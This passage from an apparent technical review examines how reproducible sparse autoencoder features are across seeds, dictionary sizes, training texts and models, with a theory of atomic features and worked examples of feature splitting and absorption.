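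Two such runs can differ because an autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Training adjusts the weights from those starting values, so a different seed can lead to a different dictionary that rebuilds the activations about equally well.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the output of a neuron block in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed.

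The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose feature A has a similarity of 0.9 with P and 0.8 with Q, while B has 0.85 with P and 0.1 with Q. Pairing A with P, its closest match, would leave B with Q, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm pairs A with Q and B with P, for a total of 1.65.

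The algorithm paired features twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this rule the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared only 30%.

The threshold of 0.7 has some support in the data, because the similarities formed a high group and a low group. But the features with the same partner in both pairings had an average similarity of only 0.72, so a somewhat higher threshold would presumably have given a noticeably lower share.

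Paulo and Belrose call the remaining features orphans. On average, an orphan's description predicts its activity less well than a shared feature's does, but some orphans are clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague description about single characters inside longer words. A catalogue based on the other seed would probably have lacked this feature.

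Training more dictionaries slowly reduces the share of features that have no counterpart in any other dictionary. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, so a few more runs would probably still have left some features unmatched.

Agreement fell when the dictionaries were larger or had more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that dictionaries trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their features. The L1 penalty used for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries favours agreement, but their size, up to 256 times that of the Llama dictionaries, makes it less likely. The 30%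 figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of Claude's place features would appear again in a second training run.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 used the same seed. Matches between dictionaries for different layers may partly reflect this.

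### Features that return and features that do not

With only two dictionaries, a feature either has a match or lacks one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, which let them estimate how likely each feature is to return. For feature $i$ of one dictionary, with direction $d_i$, the estimate is

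$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a direction } d' \text{ such that } \cos(d_i,d')\ge 0.7}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Most features returned in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

This looks much better than the 42% for Pythia, but the two studies counted matches differently. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. The GPT-2 dictionaries were also half as large. Even for a single pair of dictionaries, the level of agreement depends on how it is measured. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures for the same pair: an average similarity, and the shares of features that match under a looser and a stricter rule.

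Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the machine-written descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Unstable features thus tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

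Unstable features also have less effect on the model. The researchers compared switching off a number of stable features with switching off four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

Features for place names may be unstable even though place names are not fragments. The average unstable feature in this study was active on about one token in 560, whereas a London borough may come up once in 10 million. A dictionary of 16,384 features is too small to include many concepts that rare, so the study cannot show how stable their features would be. But rarer features were generally less stable, which suggests that features for such rare concepts may be less stable too.

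An unstable feature may also come from one of many equally good ways to divide up the same region of activation space. One run might learn three directions at right angles, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run might learn (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also at right angles and span the same three dimensions. No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no directions would match at a threshold of 0.7.

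Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the unstable features of one dictionary spanned a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and that this part closely matched the part spanned by the unstable features of other dictionaries. This is evidence that the unstable features are not pure noise. But the shared part still amounted to about 60% of the available dimensions, by their measure, so the match is little help in identifying which concepts it contains.

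One remedy when building a catalogue is to combine training runs. The researchers pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear in repeated training. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. The resulting list is more dependable but not more complete, because the selection discards clear but unstable features, such as the one for country names in court citations.

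### A theory of atomic features

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a universal list of the model's features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes instead that a fixed list exists, and works out how much dictionaries from repeated training should still differ.

Its postulate is that every activation follows the formula for sparse sums exactly, with at most $K$ of the $M$ directions active. The features in this list are called atoms. The directions must also satisfy

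$$\lVert Av\rVert\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert\qquad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries,}$$

where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the $M$ directions and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This guarantees that one can tell from an activation which atoms are in it. If two different lists of $K$ strengths gave the same activation, their difference would be a non-zero $v$ with $Av=0$, which the condition rules out.

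The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that also describes every activation exactly. If the activations are varied enough, no such dictionary can describe them all with fewer than $K$ active features each. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features in total must use at least $2K$ active features for at least one activation. With $K=50$, removing even one feature would therefore raise the number needed for some activation to at least 100. A dictionary with the same size and the same limit on active features as the atoms must contain the same features, though possibly in a different order.

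The paper explains the pressure with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But they would then have to describe a tree on its own as "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk", so they would need as many words as before and longer descriptions.

The proof turns this into a matching problem. It links each atom to the entries of the competing dictionary that are needed to rebuild its direction. If the competitor never uses $2K$ features, every group of atoms is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. A classic result in combinatorics, Hall's theorem, then gives every atom an entry of its own, so the competitor cannot be smaller than the list of atoms. (The researchers used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and published formal versions for the proof-checking program Lean.)

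For data to be "varied enough", every combination of $K$ atoms must occur in many different proportions. With $K=2$, there would have to be texts about Belgium and waffles, and others about osmium and liverworts, with each pair appearing in more than a handful of ratios. Real text does not meet this condition. The theorem also does not rule out competing dictionaries with more than $M$ entries, and nobody knows $M$ for any real model.

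### The recovery principle

In practice, dictionaries are probably much smaller than the list of atoms, and they rebuild activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms ranked below the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ then has a feature that closely matches atom $i$, both in direction and in when it is active, whenever

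$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m).$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms. If $C$ were 10 and the shares of the atoms below rank $m$ totaled 0.001, the guarantee would cover every atom active on at least 1% of texts.

The proof starts with a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms. This dictionary makes errors only on texts that contain a rarer atom, so its average error is at most $K$ times $T(m)$. A trained dictionary whose error is close to the best possible must therefore be approximately right about any atom whose frequency is much higher than this bound. To isolate a single atom, the proof compares texts that share only that atom. For example, if some texts combine Belgium with waffles and others combine Belgium with cycling, exactly one learned feature must be needed for both kinds of text, and its direction must be close to that of Belgium.

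This argument fails if one atom never occurs without another. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that classical recovery results typically assume that features occur independently and that their directions overlap little. The recovery principle only requires that each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom. Even that is doubtful for Brussels and Belgium, but the paper has a separate theorem for such nested categories, which predicts that large enough dictionaries have features for both.

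The guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. Suppose the shares follow a power law with exponent 2, so that $p_i=c/i^2$ for some constant $c$. The sum of the shares below rank $m$ is then approximately

$$T(m)\approx\int_m^\infty\frac{c}{t^2}\,dt=\frac{c}{m},$$

and the condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{i^2}\ge\frac{C\,c}{m},\qquad\text{or}\qquad i\le\sqrt{m/C}.$$

The number of guaranteed atoms therefore grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Ignoring the constant factor, it is about 23 for a dictionary of 512 features, 64 for 4,096 and 362 for 131,072. With an exponent of 1, the pure form of Zipf's law, there is no such guarantee.

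Leaving out the constant $C$ also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. The published proof shrinks a radius $K$ times, each time by a factor of at least $16K$, and then raises the result to a power above $K$. With $K=32$, this makes $C$ larger than $10^{3000}$, so the formula guarantees nothing for any practical dictionary. The researchers say the bound is not tight, and their simulations recovered far more atoms than it guarantees. The Claude dictionaries also did far better. In them, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was about one over the number of live features. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect that common atoms come first and that larger dictionaries add to them, but it gives no useful estimate of how many.

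The principle allows for differences between seeds. Two dictionaries with errors close to the best possible must both contain the guaranteed atoms, but their remaining entries can differ. Disagreement like that in Llama 3 therefore does not refute the theory. To test the theory, the researchers derived predictions about dictionaries that differ in size and training text.

### Agreement across size, text and models

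The researchers tested these predictions on the embedding models from Google and Nvidia that supplied the milkvetch features. The 90 million texts came from 13 collections of questions, answers and passages that Nvidia had used to adapt its model. For each model, they trained nine TopK dictionaries, doubling the size each time from 512 to 131,072. The number of active features per text rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

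Many features of a small dictionary are predicted to appear in every larger one too. The researchers call a direction persistent if it has a one-to-one match in each larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the Gemini model, they trained a second dictionary at each of three sizes, using different random seeds.

| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second seed, Gemini |
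|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions at size 4,096 survived in all five larger dictionaries. This is hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries replace every broad feature with narrower ones. However, the rows are not directly comparable, because a direction in the smallest dictionary has to pass eight tests, while one in the largest dictionary listed here has to pass only two.

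At size 32,768, a second seed reproduced only 54.5% of the directions, and 48.5% were persistent. Much of the apparent effect of size there could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

As dictionaries grew larger, the share of directions that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% to 54.5%, but the number of matched directions rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. The number of unmatched directions grew even faster, and the recovery principle predicts both increases.

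As predicted, more common features were also more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one from the same dictionary in 80% to 92% of cases. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

Changing the sparsity altered the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 directions more than changing the seed did. When the researchers raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, 72.0% of the new dictionary's directions had a match in the original, and the persistent share fell from 72.6% to 58.7%.

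One test of the effect of training text used dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on five collections: the full set, the part based on Wikipedia, the part not based on it, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections compared. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, produced fewer matches on the same collections, with a maximum of 15% and a median of 1%.

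The comparison shows that similar text does not automatically give similar directions. Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, though, because they can change a lot when several directions account for nearly equal variation. A training run with a second seed on the same text would be more informative, but the paper does not report one at this size. The range also includes both independent and overlapping pairs, because the full set contains all the text of the other four, and the overlapping pairs may account for its upper end.

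Again, common features were more likely to be matched. In random pairs of one matched and one unmatched feature, the matched one was more common 84% to 93% of the time, with each feature's frequency taken from whichever of the two collections it was rarer in. A feature for a plant genus that appears almost only in Wikipedia articles would rank low by this measure, so it would be among the least likely to appear in a dictionary trained on other text.

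The comparison between the two models is the hardest test, because their vectors have different lengths and so their directions cannot be compared. The researchers instead correlated the features' strengths over 89 million texts. About 11,000 features of the two largest dictionaries (about 8% of each) matched at a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (about 21%) matched at 0.5 or above.

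Features like the one for milkvetches therefore appear in models from different companies without any training to make them agree, which is good evidence that these features are not accidents of one autoencoder. But over 90% of the features in each dictionary have no partner under the stricter rule, and the count is not enough to tell how many of those reflect a real difference between the models.

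### What a match at 0.7 means

Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a match at 0.7 is not a coincidence. But the two matched directions are still far from identical, with an angle of about 46 degrees between them. Their similarity is also below 0.85, the level above which Arora and colleagues' word-vector directions tended to look alike to readers.

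A feature can also pass the 0.7 threshold for persistence when the larger dictionary has no feature with the same meaning. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature whose direction is an equal mixture of San Francisco and Alcatraz, and a larger dictionary has a separate feature for each. If the two separate directions are at right angles, the mixture has a similarity of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707, with both, which is just above the threshold.

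The exclusive rule in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* would reject this match, because it accepts a pair only if neither direction has another possible partner above the threshold, and the mixture has two possible partners. Applying the rule hardly changed the match rate across training texts, from 26–59% to 25–57%, so such ambiguous partners seem to be rare there.

Which features count as shared between the two models depends on the correlation threshold. The list of 11,000 includes the feature for mechanical bearings, which has a correlation of 0.709, but leaves out the one for comments in source code, which has a correlation of 0.667 and seems no less genuine.

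Even perfect agreement would not show that a feature's label is correct. Two runs of the same method on the same activations can repeat the same mistake, and two models can learn the same quirk of the text, such as the standard notice about percent daily values. Agreement also does not show that the model uses a feature. To test this, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes removing each of two matched features in turn and comparing the effects on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, a higher share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6. Whether the two features in such a pair should also have the same label is still an open question.

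The tests also leave out text generators, the models that matter most for the earlier sections. An embedding model is trained to give related texts similar vectors, whereas the inner layers of a text generator have to hold whatever helps predict the next word, including grammar, position and half-finished words. The paper names these layers as the natural next place to test the theory. The seed studies of Pythia, Llama and GPT-2 cover such layers, but no one has shown that about 70% of a dictionary's directions survive through five larger sizes there.

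### The same directions with different active features

In one of the models, Gemini, 72.6% of features in the 4,096-feature dictionary were persistent when compared by direction, but only 59.7% when compared by the correlation of their activation strengths. The strengths matter more for a catalogue, because people name a feature after the texts that activate it.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, would end with nearly the same directions and nearly the same strengths on every input, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that stable directions are not enough for this, because with some dictionaries, two encoders that share the dictionary can rebuild activations equally well while choosing different active features for some activations.

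A small invented dictionary shows how. Let its four directions be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with at most two features active at once. Then

$$(1.4,\,1.4)=1.4\,(1,0)+1.4\,(0,1)=(0.6,\,0.8)+(0.8,\,0.6).$$

One encoder could use the first two directions for this activation and another the last two. Both encodings reconstruct the activation exactly and are equally sparse, but they share no active features. If the activation came from a text about Belgium, the word "Belgium" would be attached to different features in the two runs, even though the dictionaries are identical.

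The remedy is a condition on the directions, close to the one in the atomic theory:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\ \le\ \lVert Dz\rVert^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of directions, $z$ is a list of strengths and $\delta$ is a small number. The toy dictionary fails badly, since its directions add up to a zero vector when weighted by the strengths (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1). Checking every possible combination of features in a real dictionary would take impossibly long. Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the features active on at least one of any two inputs in the data. Researchers can measure this on a finished dictionary, but they have to assume the condition in the atomic theory.

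Nelson and colleagues also changed the autoencoder to allow negative feature strengths. Ordinary dictionaries don't allow them, so they often contain pairs of features that point in opposite directions. With negative strengths, one feature can represent both directions. According to the paper, two versions of the redesigned autoencoder gave more stable results than a standard TopK one and reconstructed activations more accurately. Features that can take either sign are harder to name, since their positive and negative activations may need separate descriptions.

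### One dictionary for several models

All these comparisons match features after training. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary for four open language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to stand for the same thing in all four.

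The models split text into tokens differently, so the method first cuts each text into stretches that end at the same place for every model. The four encoders then score all features, and the method scales the scores so that no model dominates. During training, half of the selections use the sum of the four sets of scores, and the other half use the scores of one model picked at random, so that the dictionary can later be used with a single model.

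The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average when each model selected its own features, compared with 83.1% for four separate dictionaries. Reconstructing one model's activations from another model's feature strengths explained about 75% of the variance. Feature strengths correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models for shared features as for features matched after separate training.

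This is weaker evidence for shared concepts than it appears, because the training rewards agreement between the models. Part of the loss measures how well one model's feature strengths rebuild another's activations, and the joint selection forces all four models to use the same features. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures directly reflect this pressure, and they claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for these four models. The 11,000 matches between the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries are better evidence because they arose without this pressure, although the share of matches is much smaller.

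A shared dictionary would still be practical for cataloguing. Among descriptions that passed a clarity check, those written once for all four models scored about as well as those written for separate dictionaries. Someone could name a feature for Luxembourg once and look it up in each model, or attach a new model to the finished dictionary and keep the names. The method is less suited to finding concepts that only one model represents. If only one of the four had a clear direction for an obscure genus of plants, the other three would not help select a feature for it, and the dictionary would probably leave it out.

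## Broad and narrow categories in labelled hierarchies

A text about milkvetches is also about legumes, plants and living things, and a mention of Alcatraz is also a mention of San Francisco, California and the United States. Places and species nearly always belong to nested categories like these, which are hard for a sparse autoencoder to represent. It would need several features active at once for a single name to represent every level separately, but it is trained to use as few as possible.

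A feature for a broad category can disappear from a larger dictionary, or remain in it with gaps. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for San Francisco that does not activate on texts about Alcatraz. Frequency alone does not explain this, because a broad category is at least as common as any of its parts, and common concepts tend to get features first.

### Splitting

Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's 1M dictionary, two features in its place in the 4M dictionary, and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. Researchers call this replacement of a broad feature by narrower ones feature splitting.

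Splitting a feature can make a catalogue better or worse. If the 34M dictionary had a feature for the whole city as well as the narrow ones, it would be more detailed. But if the narrow features have replaced the broad one, the dictionary no longer has an entry for San Francisco, and anyone searching for texts about the city would have to find and combine the eleven features. A coverage test could also count the city as missing, even though the dictionary now describes it in more detail.

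*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that, for two embedding models, larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. It measured a feature's breadth as the share of texts on which the feature was clearly active, meaning its strength was above the median of all positive strengths in that dictionary. If larger dictionaries split every broad feature, broad features should have become scarce as the dictionaries grew.

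For comparison, the researchers grouped the same texts with k-means, which puts each text into exactly one cluster. The clusters got smaller as their number grew. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because 131,072 clusters must each hold 1/131,072 of the texts on average, whereas a text can activate up to 128 features in the largest dictionary. The steady number of broad features is more informative because, together with the many directions that persist in every larger dictionary, it suggests that splitting affects some broad features and leaves many others intact.

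### Absorption

A broad feature can also stay in the dictionary but stop responding to some of its cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They studied the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They trained probes to identify the first letter from a model's activations, looked for features that also identified it, and examined the words on which the probe was right but those features were inactive.

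In one example, a feature for words that start with S did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included part of the direction for the letter, so the reconstruction still contained the information about the letter. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called absorption, in many dictionaries for language models and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to remove it.

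The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such gaps. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the activation for "short" is $s+w$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds it with two strengths of 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. Now replace the feature for the word with one that points along the mixture:

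$$s+w=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{s+w}{\sqrt2}.$$

By itself, this feature reconstructs the activation with a strength of about 1.41 and a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good, and the dictionary has the same number of features. The letter feature has to be inactive on "short" but can still respond to every other word that starts with S, and the penalty falls by $0.59\lambda$ each time "short" occurs. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another feature.

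The same reduction in active features is possible wherever one category lies inside another. If a Brussels feature included the direction for Belgium, the Belgium feature could stay off in texts about Brussels. The Belgium feature's strongest examples would look as convincing as before, because a list of texts on which a feature is active leaves out the texts it misses. Absorption may also explain some of the misses in Anthropic's sensitivity check, although the check did not establish their cause.

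### Features that decompose further

If a narrow feature has absorbed a broad one, its direction is a mixture that should be separable into parts. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask tried this by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from a few more basic ones. It split the direction of an Einstein feature into science, fame, German, astronomy, energy and words that start with E.

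They concluded that a feature can respond to one recognisable thing without being a basic unit. The number of entries in the catalogue therefore depends on where the decomposition stops. One dictionary might have a feature for Einstein, while another might represent him as a combination of features for scientists, Germans and famous people.

However, a decomposition can be interpretable even if the model doesn't build its representation of Einstein from those parts. Related features often have similar directions, and a second autoencoder can reduce its error by learning what they share. Energy and astronomy may be parts of the Einstein direction because the model combines them, or because texts about Einstein often mention them.

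*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* attributes such mixtures to dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. In its example, a feature from the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary responds to various senses of "transform". The researchers rebuilt this feature's direction by adding directions from the 131,072-feature dictionary one at a time until the squared error was below 0.05, which took 17 directions. The feature for the word "transform" had the largest coefficient, 0.68. The others included features for the Transformers films and toys (0.20), change in general (0.17), electrical transformers (0.16) and mathematical operations such as rotations (0.06).

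Texts that activated the mixed feature usually activated one or more of the narrower ones. A question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons activated the feature for the franchise, and one about the cores of electrical transformers activated the electrical feature. But many texts that activated the feature for change did not activate the mixed feature. The parts of a feature's direction therefore don't reliably show when the feature fires. For example, an Einstein feature whose direction decomposes into science, fame and German need not fire on other German scientists.

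### Pets, dogs and cats

The paper calls such mixtures molecules and the basic features atoms. Its smallest example has three atoms: pet, cat and dog. Their directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A text about a cat has the activation pet + cat, and a text about a dog has pet + dog. What the autoencoder learns depends on how many features it can use for this family.

| Features available | Directions | Active on the cat text | Active on the dog text | Squared error |
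|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | the one feature, at 1.22 | the one feature, at 1.22 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | the cat mixture, at 1.41 | the dog mixture, at 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | pet and cat, at 1 each | pet and dog, at 1 each | 0 |

With one feature, the autoencoder can't tell cats from dogs, but its feature is active on every pet. With two, it rebuilds both texts exactly, and each feature is a mixture that includes the pet direction, but no feature is active on both texts. With three, it can have a separate pet feature again.

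This pattern would explain how a broad category can be present in a small dictionary, missing from a medium-sized one and present again in a large one. The paper calls this mesoscale feature splitting and predicts that San Francisco would also get its own feature back in a large enough dictionary with enough active features per token.

The return is not automatic, because the two features in the table already rebuild both texts exactly and the third brings no improvement. An L1 penalty would even favour the mixtures, which have a total strength of 1.41 per text, compared with 2 for the three-feature solution. An autoencoder limited to one feature per text can't use the three-feature solution, however large its dictionary is.

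A separate pet feature becomes useful when the strengths vary. A text that is strongly about pets and only slightly about dogs might have a strength of 1 for pet and 0.3 for dog. The dog mixture adds both directions in equal amounts, so its closest fit is 0.65 of each, with a squared error of 0.245. Separate features for pet and dog rebuild the activation exactly.

Variation in strength also determines whether absorption can be exact. Suppose a text has strengths of 0.3 for pet and 0.8 for dog. If the dog mixture supplies the right amount of dog, it also supplies 0.8 of pet, so the pet feature would need a strength of −0.5 to correct the total, which ordinary dictionaries don't allow. The paper's theorem on nested categories relies on this by assuming that a narrow category is sometimes stronger than the broad one that contains it. If the narrow category is never stronger, the argument against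 absorption no longer works.

The theorem also assumes that each active family contributes its broad category and exactly one of two narrow ones. Real texts do not always meet this condition. A page on pet insurance may mention no particular animal, and a page on introducing a kitten to a puppy mentions two.

### Containment without categories

To test whether real dictionaries keep both levels, researchers need pairs of broad and narrow categories. They could take these pairs from the dictionary itself, as in the search that produced the potato and jazz lineages, but the links found this way don't always connect a category to one of its members. For example, a notice about percent daily values appeared under "food".

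*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) counts how often containment between features looks like a taxonomy. It calls a link taxonomic if the two features share at least four of their top eight tokens. It calls all other links predictive, meaning that one feature helps predict the contexts in which the other fires. In a core group of 916 links, 99.6% were predictive, as were 95.2% of the other 3,409. One lineage began with a feature for paragraph openings, passed through a middle level with no clear theme, and ended in features for particular words.

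The test is too strict to show that taxonomies are rare. A broad feature has only eight top tokens, so it can share four of them with at most two narrow features whose tokens don't overlap. If a feature for food had ten such features below it, for cheeses, potatoes, sausages and so on, at least eight of the ten links would count as predictive, even though all ten join a category to one of its members. The lineage from paragraph openings to single words is better evidence, because it isn't a taxonomy, whatever the threshold.

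### The test on prefixes, cities and species

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* avoids the problem by taking its hierarchies from outside sources. Its three hierarchies are based on the first letters of English words, the locations of cities in the GeoNames database, and the classification of organisms in GBIF, an international database of biodiversity records.

| Hierarchy | Texts | Levels, with number of categories | Parent–child pairs |
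|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200,000 common English words | first letter (26), first two letters (216) | 216 |
| Cities | questions about 69,182 cities | continent (6), country (87) | 87 |
| Organisms | 382,781 names of 123,495 species | kingdom (4), phylum (12), class (33), order (131), family (276), genus (43) | 453 |

The researchers kept only categories with at least 100 words, cities or species, so the list has far fewer genera than families, although there are far more genera in nature. They also used only species with at least one English name in the database. The collection included each species' scientific name, plus 259,286 English names.

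The researchers divided the words, cities and species into two halves. For each category, they used one half to find the single feature, and the threshold on its strength, that gave the highest F1, then measured F1 on the other half. To score well for the legume family, for example, a feature had to respond to legumes that were not used to choose it. They ran this search in all nine dictionaries for each of the two models and averaged the scores over the categories at each level.

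At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, with 65,536 or 131,072 features. Scores for continents and kingdoms did not fall as scores for countries and families rose. Larger dictionaries also recovered both parent and child in more pairs, counting a pair only if the two had different features and each scored above 0.6. These results are the best evidence so far against the view that larger dictionaries must lose broad categories as they gain narrow ones.

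The averages are less useful for comparing levels, because a high F1 is easier to reach for a very common category. If 60% of the names in a test were animals, a feature active on every name would score 0.75 for animals even though it didn't distinguish them from anything else. Comparing dictionaries avoids this problem because the categories stay the same. Larger dictionaries offer more features to choose from, which can raise scores by chance, but testing on a separate half limits this.

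The narrowest categories in the test are countries for places and genera with at least 100 species for organisms. Despite the names of the collections, it does not look for features for individual cities or species. For example, it measures whether a feature for Georgia responds to questions about Tbilisi, but not whether Tbilisi has its own feature. A dictionary could therefore do well at every level and still lack features for most London boroughs.

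For the geographic part, the researchers embedded two questions about each city rather than its name alone. One asked which country the city is in, and the other asked which continent. They found that without these questions, no dictionary could detect the continent reliably. Although Rabat is in Africa, an embedding model apparently need not represent Africa strongly when it processes "Rabat".

Continents and countries were tested with different questions, so a recovered pair does not show that both features were active on the same text. Each question may have activated only the feature for its own level. The absorption problem arises only when both levels are present together, so the word and organism tests are more relevant to it.

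The organism test uses bare names, but spelling can still help a feature pick out a group. The first word of a scientific name is the genus, so a feature for the string "Astragalus" would respond to the scientific name of every milkvetch. But only 32% of the names in the collection are scientific. A feature that responded to all the scientific names in an average genus and none of the English ones would have a recall of 0.32, and even with perfect precision its F1 would be 0.49. To pass 0.6, it would normally have to respond to some English names as well. Many of those also share a word, such as "milkvetch", so a pass shows that a feature joins different names for a group but is only weak evidence that it represents the group's biology.

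### How the letter A was lost and found

Averages over hundreds of categories could hide broad features that vanish and return. In the first-letter test, for example, F1 for words that start with A fell as the Gemini dictionaries grew, then rose again in the largest ones. F1 for some other letters dipped in the same way.

In each dictionary, they took the feature that best matched the letter A and measured how many words it detected for each second letter.

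| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

The four groups contain 70, 339, 292 and 456 test words. Across all four groups, the feature was active on about 96% of the words with the smallest dictionary, 37% with the 2,048-feature dictionary, and 96% with the largest. Someone inspecting the 2,048-feature dictionary would still have found a feature that was active on many words starting with A, and might have named it "starts with A" without noticing that it missed most words starting with "ab".

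In the middle dictionary, other features activated on the words that the general feature missed. One activated on 87.3% of the words in the "ab" group, another on 88.7% of those in "ap" and a third on 78.3% of those in "as". Their directions were mixtures, as in the pets example. The direction of the "ab" feature was about 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the A direction. The middle dictionary had no special feature for "ah", by far the smallest of the four groups, and the general feature still activated on all the "ah" words.

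The paper measures these mixtures against the directions in the largest dictionary, which count as pure by construction, so it can't show that the largest dictionary has stopped mixing. The recall figures don't have this weakness, because the researchers measured them on words. Some ambiguity remained even in the largest dictionary, where the same feature was the best match for both "ac" and "ak".

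### Too few active features

The largest dictionaries recovered the broad feature for the letter A, but they were also allowed four times as many active features per text as the small dictionaries that had lost it. The recovery may therefore not be an effect of size.

When the researchers raised the limit to 128 active features in smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. The pets example supports this, because a limit of one forces the autoencoder to combine "pet" with "cat" in one feature and "pet" with "dog" in another, while a limit of two lets it give each concept its own feature.

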